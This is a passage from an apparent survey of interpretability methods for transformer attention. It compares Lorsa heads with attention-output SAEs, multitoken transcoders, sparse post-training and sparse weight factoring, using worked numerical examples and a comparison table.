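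Lorsa induction heads probably do work with earlier previous-token heads. The induction head for "you" has keys that respond to features such as "previous token is 'thank'", and some earlier attention layer must have moved that information. He et al. identified these features with SAEs but did not trace them to particular Lorsa heads. Rank-one heads may make the link harder to find. A previous-token head in the original model can record many different words, while a Lorsa head covers one word or a narrow class, such as "can" and "could". A general induction pattern would then depend on hundreds of earlier heads, each weakly connected to it, and a search for strong pairs would miss them.

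One could test this by adding up the contributions of all earlier Lorsa heads that record the previous token and checking whether the total explains the attention score. Another test would use the query-key lists for Qwen3-1.7B to check whether the same earlier Lorsa heads are among the main contributors to a later head's attention on many unrelated texts. If so, those earlier heads are good candidates for the systematic composition that He and colleagues were looking for.

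## Other ways to break attention into sparse parts

A Lorsa layer computes its own attention patterns, so tracing a Lorsa head explains where that layer attends, which may differ from where the original model attends. Most other methods stay closer to the original patterns and make something else sparse, such as the layer's output or weights. One method retrains the model so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens.

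### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

In June 2024, ten months before Lorsa, Kissane and colleagues published attention-output SAEs, which break down the combined output of the original heads at each token. One learned feature predicts "board" by induction. In "blackboard … black", it is active at the second "black".

Direct feature attribution, described earlier, can divide a feature's strength among heads as well as tokens. Suppose five heads write the "board" feature. The table uses invented numbers and shows only each head's contribution from the earlier "board" to the second "black". This contribution is the head's attention weight on "board" times the value it reads there for the feature.

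| Original head | Attention to "board" | Value for the feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | | **4.0** |

The sum shows that "board" supplied a strength of 4.0. Explaining why the model took it from there means explaining five attention weights, each from a different QK circuit. A Lorsa head could produce the same 4.0 with one attention weight of 0.8 and a value of 5, which leaves only one pattern to explain. But the original model uses the five patterns, so the simpler account might not describe how it produces the 4.0.

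Kissane and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of the model's loss that the SAE recovers. Unlike a raw rise in loss, this measure has a baseline, since deleting the layer's output scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%. In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, the SAE used an average of 20 features per token and recovered 85%. The researchers judged 80% of 30 randomly chosen live features interpretable, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. In layer 6 of Gemma-2B, a larger model, the SAE used 90 features per token and recovered 75%, and they judged 66% of the sampled features interpretable.

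They also searched a million tokens for places where the text fitted the "board" pattern but the feature did not activate. They found 68 and checked each by hand, and in all of them "board" would have been a poor prediction, often because another word was more likely. A similar search would be a good test of Lorsa's induction head for "you", whose description is based on its strongest activations.

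Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output features to circuit graphs that already contained transcoder features. The new nodes showed the layer and token where attention had acted, but they helped less than the team expected because readers could often guess them from the rest of the graph. Attention-output SAEs are the only alternative that He and colleagues compared with Lorsa at length. They found that the SAE had lower reconstruction error and that the two methods had similar interpretability scores.

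### Splitting only what each head moves

A second approach is to keep every original attention pattern and look for sparse directions in each head's OV circuit. In the "Harry Potter" example, the induction head attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and retrieves a high-dimensional value vector. A dictionary for that head would rewrite the vector as a combination of a few learned directions, one of which might represent "Potter". The head's output matrix then turns that direction into a higher probability for the word.

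He and colleagues mention sparse dictionary learning and independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently, as ways to find the directions. For this approach they cite Ameisen and Batson's work on successor heads, from Anthropic's September 2024 updates.

The earlier test closest to a direct comparison froze the original query and key weights, which raised Lorsa's error by about a tenth. The frozen layer is still less constrained than a strict OV decomposition, because its value vectors can use directions that the original head ignores, so a strict decomposition of the same size and sparsity could do no better than the best frozen layer.

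Using the model's 32 original patterns instead of 256 learned ones would reduce the estimated computation for a Llama layer from 437 million multiplications per token to about 175 million, and halve the number of trained parameters. Any explanation of a pattern would also apply to the model itself. However, a unit spread over three heads would appear as three separate units, which is the problem Lorsa was designed to solve.

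### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues' multitoken transcoders can combine several original heads in one feature. They described the design in *Progress on Attention*, which appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread on 28 April 2025, the same month as the Lorsa paper. The earlier comparison between features that blend heads and features restricted to one head used these models. A feature has three parts:

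- An encoder computes its strength $f_j\ge 0$ at each source token, as in an SAE.
- A head-loading vector $c$ blends the original attention patterns into one pattern for the feature, $B_{ij}=\sum_h c_h A^h_{ij}$.
- A decoder writes along a fixed direction $d$ at the receiving token, so the output is $\sum_j B_{ij}f_j\,d$.

Suppose a feature has strength 4 at token 2 and zero elsewhere. Two original heads attend from token 5 to token 2 with weights 0.6 and 0.3, and the feature's loadings on them are 1 and 0.5. The blended weight is $0.6+0.5\times0.3=0.75$, so the feature writes $3d$ at token 5.

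In a multitoken transcoder, the encoder determines which source tokens contribute before any information moves between tokens. A Lorsa head instead reads a value at every token and moves these values to the receiving token, where only the top K heads are kept.

The blend can also contain negative attention. Jermyn et al. often found features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which may detect changes between tokens. Another feature tracks negative sentiment that is about to be reversed, such as in "not bad", and its output changes sign after the reversal. A Lorsa head with a softmax and a ReLU can't attend negatively or change the sign of its output, so Lorsa would need at least two heads for each of these behaviours.

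The team trained 100,000 features on one layer of an 18-layer model. To avoid dead features, the researchers added a small penalty on activations below zero, which they describe as easy and effective. Most Lorsa heads are dead, so this is a practical point in favour of the design, although the two groups used different models and training methods.

Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether it helps to learn features together with how attention moves them. They trained an encoder as an ordinary SAE and added a second decoder that had to send each feature through a single attention head. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of a transcoder trained to move information from the start. The error was somewhat lower than the transcoder's when very few features were active, but similar or substantially higher otherwise. This supports training values and attention patterns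 jointly, as Lorsa does, over choosing the features first.

### Explaining the patterns

Multitoken transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they cannot explain how the model computes those patterns. To explain this, the team tried QK diagonalisation, which passes an original head's queries and keys through two separate encoders. Each query feature is multiplied only by its paired key feature, and the sum of these products must reproduce the attention pattern.

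The researchers struggled to get the normalised squared error below about 0.25 with one-dimensional features while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. In almost every version, only about a thousand induction features contributed much, however many features the model had. Some were quite specific, such as features for induction on surnames or on syllables in words that begin with C or K.

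The result resembles Lorsa's loss of accuracy with small QK dimensions. The same caution applies, because the original attention patterns may already mix several units. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues described another method on the Transformer Circuits Thread. It explains the original patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to circuit graphs. When several heads write the same feature, the method still requires an explanation of each head's pattern.

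### Letting the rank vary

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried the replacement layer described earlier, which is the closest relative of Lorsa. Of the penalties on rank that the team considered, the one they found best in theory was, for each head,

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Take $\beta=\tfrac34$ and let every nonzero singular value be 1.

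| Behaviour | Cost as one head | Cost as rank-one heads |
|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated associations between words | $(4\times4)^{3/4}=8$ | 4 heads, total 4 |
| Induction: any of four matches, any of four words to copy | $(4\times4)^{3/4}=8$ | 16 heads, total 16 |

The penalty therefore splits unrelated associations but keeps induction together. Lorsa would use at least four heads for the induction in the table, even if they all shared one attention pattern. A variable rank might suit the model better, because the team found that its features had no preferred number of value dimensions. But Lorsa's fixed rank leaves fewer settings to tune, and He and colleagues did scale their version.

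### Making the model's own attention sparse

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* describes further training that closes most connections between tokens. It adds a gate $g_{ij}$ to every connection in every head:

$$\sum_{j\le i} g_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,W_V x_j,\qquad g_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the score into the probability that the gate is open. For example, a head with 64 dimensions might give three tokens scores of 8, −8 and −8. After the usual division by $\sqrt{64}$, the softmax gives them weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The first gate is almost certainly open and the other two are almost certainly shut, so the head moves only 0.79 of the first token's value. An original head would also move 0.11 of each of the other two tokens' values.

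Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss near a chosen target. Draye, Lei and colleagues set the target at 3.50 for GPT-2, up from an original loss of 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. Only 0.22% of GPT-2's connections and 0.44% of OLMo's stayed active. In GPT-2, which they trained on 64-token texts, that is fewer than ten connections per head per text. They say the original loss is retained, which is slightly generous, because increases of 0.02 and 0.04 nats lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 2% and 4%.

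On a prompt that required copying a letter from an earlier sequence, nine heads of the sparse GPT-2 accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, while the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to reach the same share. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

The sparse model also makes it easier to see how one transcoder feature influences another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five connections between tokens carry 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small". The original model needs more than forty heads to carry the same share. The researchers then traced what determined the queries and keys of those five connections, much as one would for a Lorsa head. Averaged over ten graphs, explaining 90% of an influence took 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model.

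However, the simpler circuits belong to a retrained model, and the original may reach the same answers differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. Lorsa leaves the model unchanged but introduces reconstruction error.

A sparse attention pattern does not by itself separate a head's functions. A head with one open connection can still move a name in one text and a number in another, because its value vector has dozens of dimensions. One could train Lorsa on the sparse model to split those values, and the Lorsa heads might then need simpler attention patterns.

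### Factoring the weight matrices

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the weights directly. They approximate a matrix $W$ by a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. In column notation,

$$Wx\approx\sum_m s_m\,(r_m\cdot x).$$

Each unit $m$ reads a few coordinates of $x$, computes one number and writes to a few coordinates of the result. In an attention layer, for example, a unit in the value weights might read three coordinates at "Potter" and write to two coordinates of a head's value vector. The head moves this vector to the second "Harry" using its usual softmax attention, and units in the output matrix write it to the residual stream. Researchers can also remove a unit from the query or key weights and see how the attention pattern changes.

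Most of the tests replaced a single MLP matrix. In those tests, the model predicted text as well as it did with transcoders, though the method used less than 1% of their training data, and its circuits needed fewer connections. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, but the errors accumulated, so they had to fine-tune the nonzero entries. This still takes much less computation than training a model with sparse weights from scratch, which they say takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as training a comparable dense model.

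The units have rank one, like Lorsa's OV matrices, but without a top-K step they can be active at every token. Their strongest activations may therefore reveal less about them. The individual coordinates they read also may not be meaningful, because features can point in any direction in the residual stream.

### Where direct comparisons are missing

| Method | Source of the attention pattern | What it leaves to explain | Direct comparison with Lorsa |
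|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Several original heads per feature | Each of those heads' patterns | Error and interpretability scores |
| OV decomposition | One original head per unit | The pattern, and units spread over heads | Only the test with frozen queries and keys |
| Multitoken transcoder | A blend of original heads | Each pattern in the blend | None |
| Sparse post-training | The retrained model | What the open connections carry | None |
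| Sparse weight decomposition | The factored query and key weights | How the units jointly form a pattern | None |

Comparing Lorsa with multitoken transcoders would be especially useful, because both learn features that write along one direction and can span several original heads. If the transcoders' blends of the original attention patterns fitted as well as Lorsa's learned patterns, Lorsa's extra query and key weights would be hard to justify on accuracy alone. The comparison would need a common way to count active features. A multitoken transcoder feature is counted at the token where it starts, though it may then write at a hundred later tokens, whereas a Lorsa head is counted at every token where it writes.
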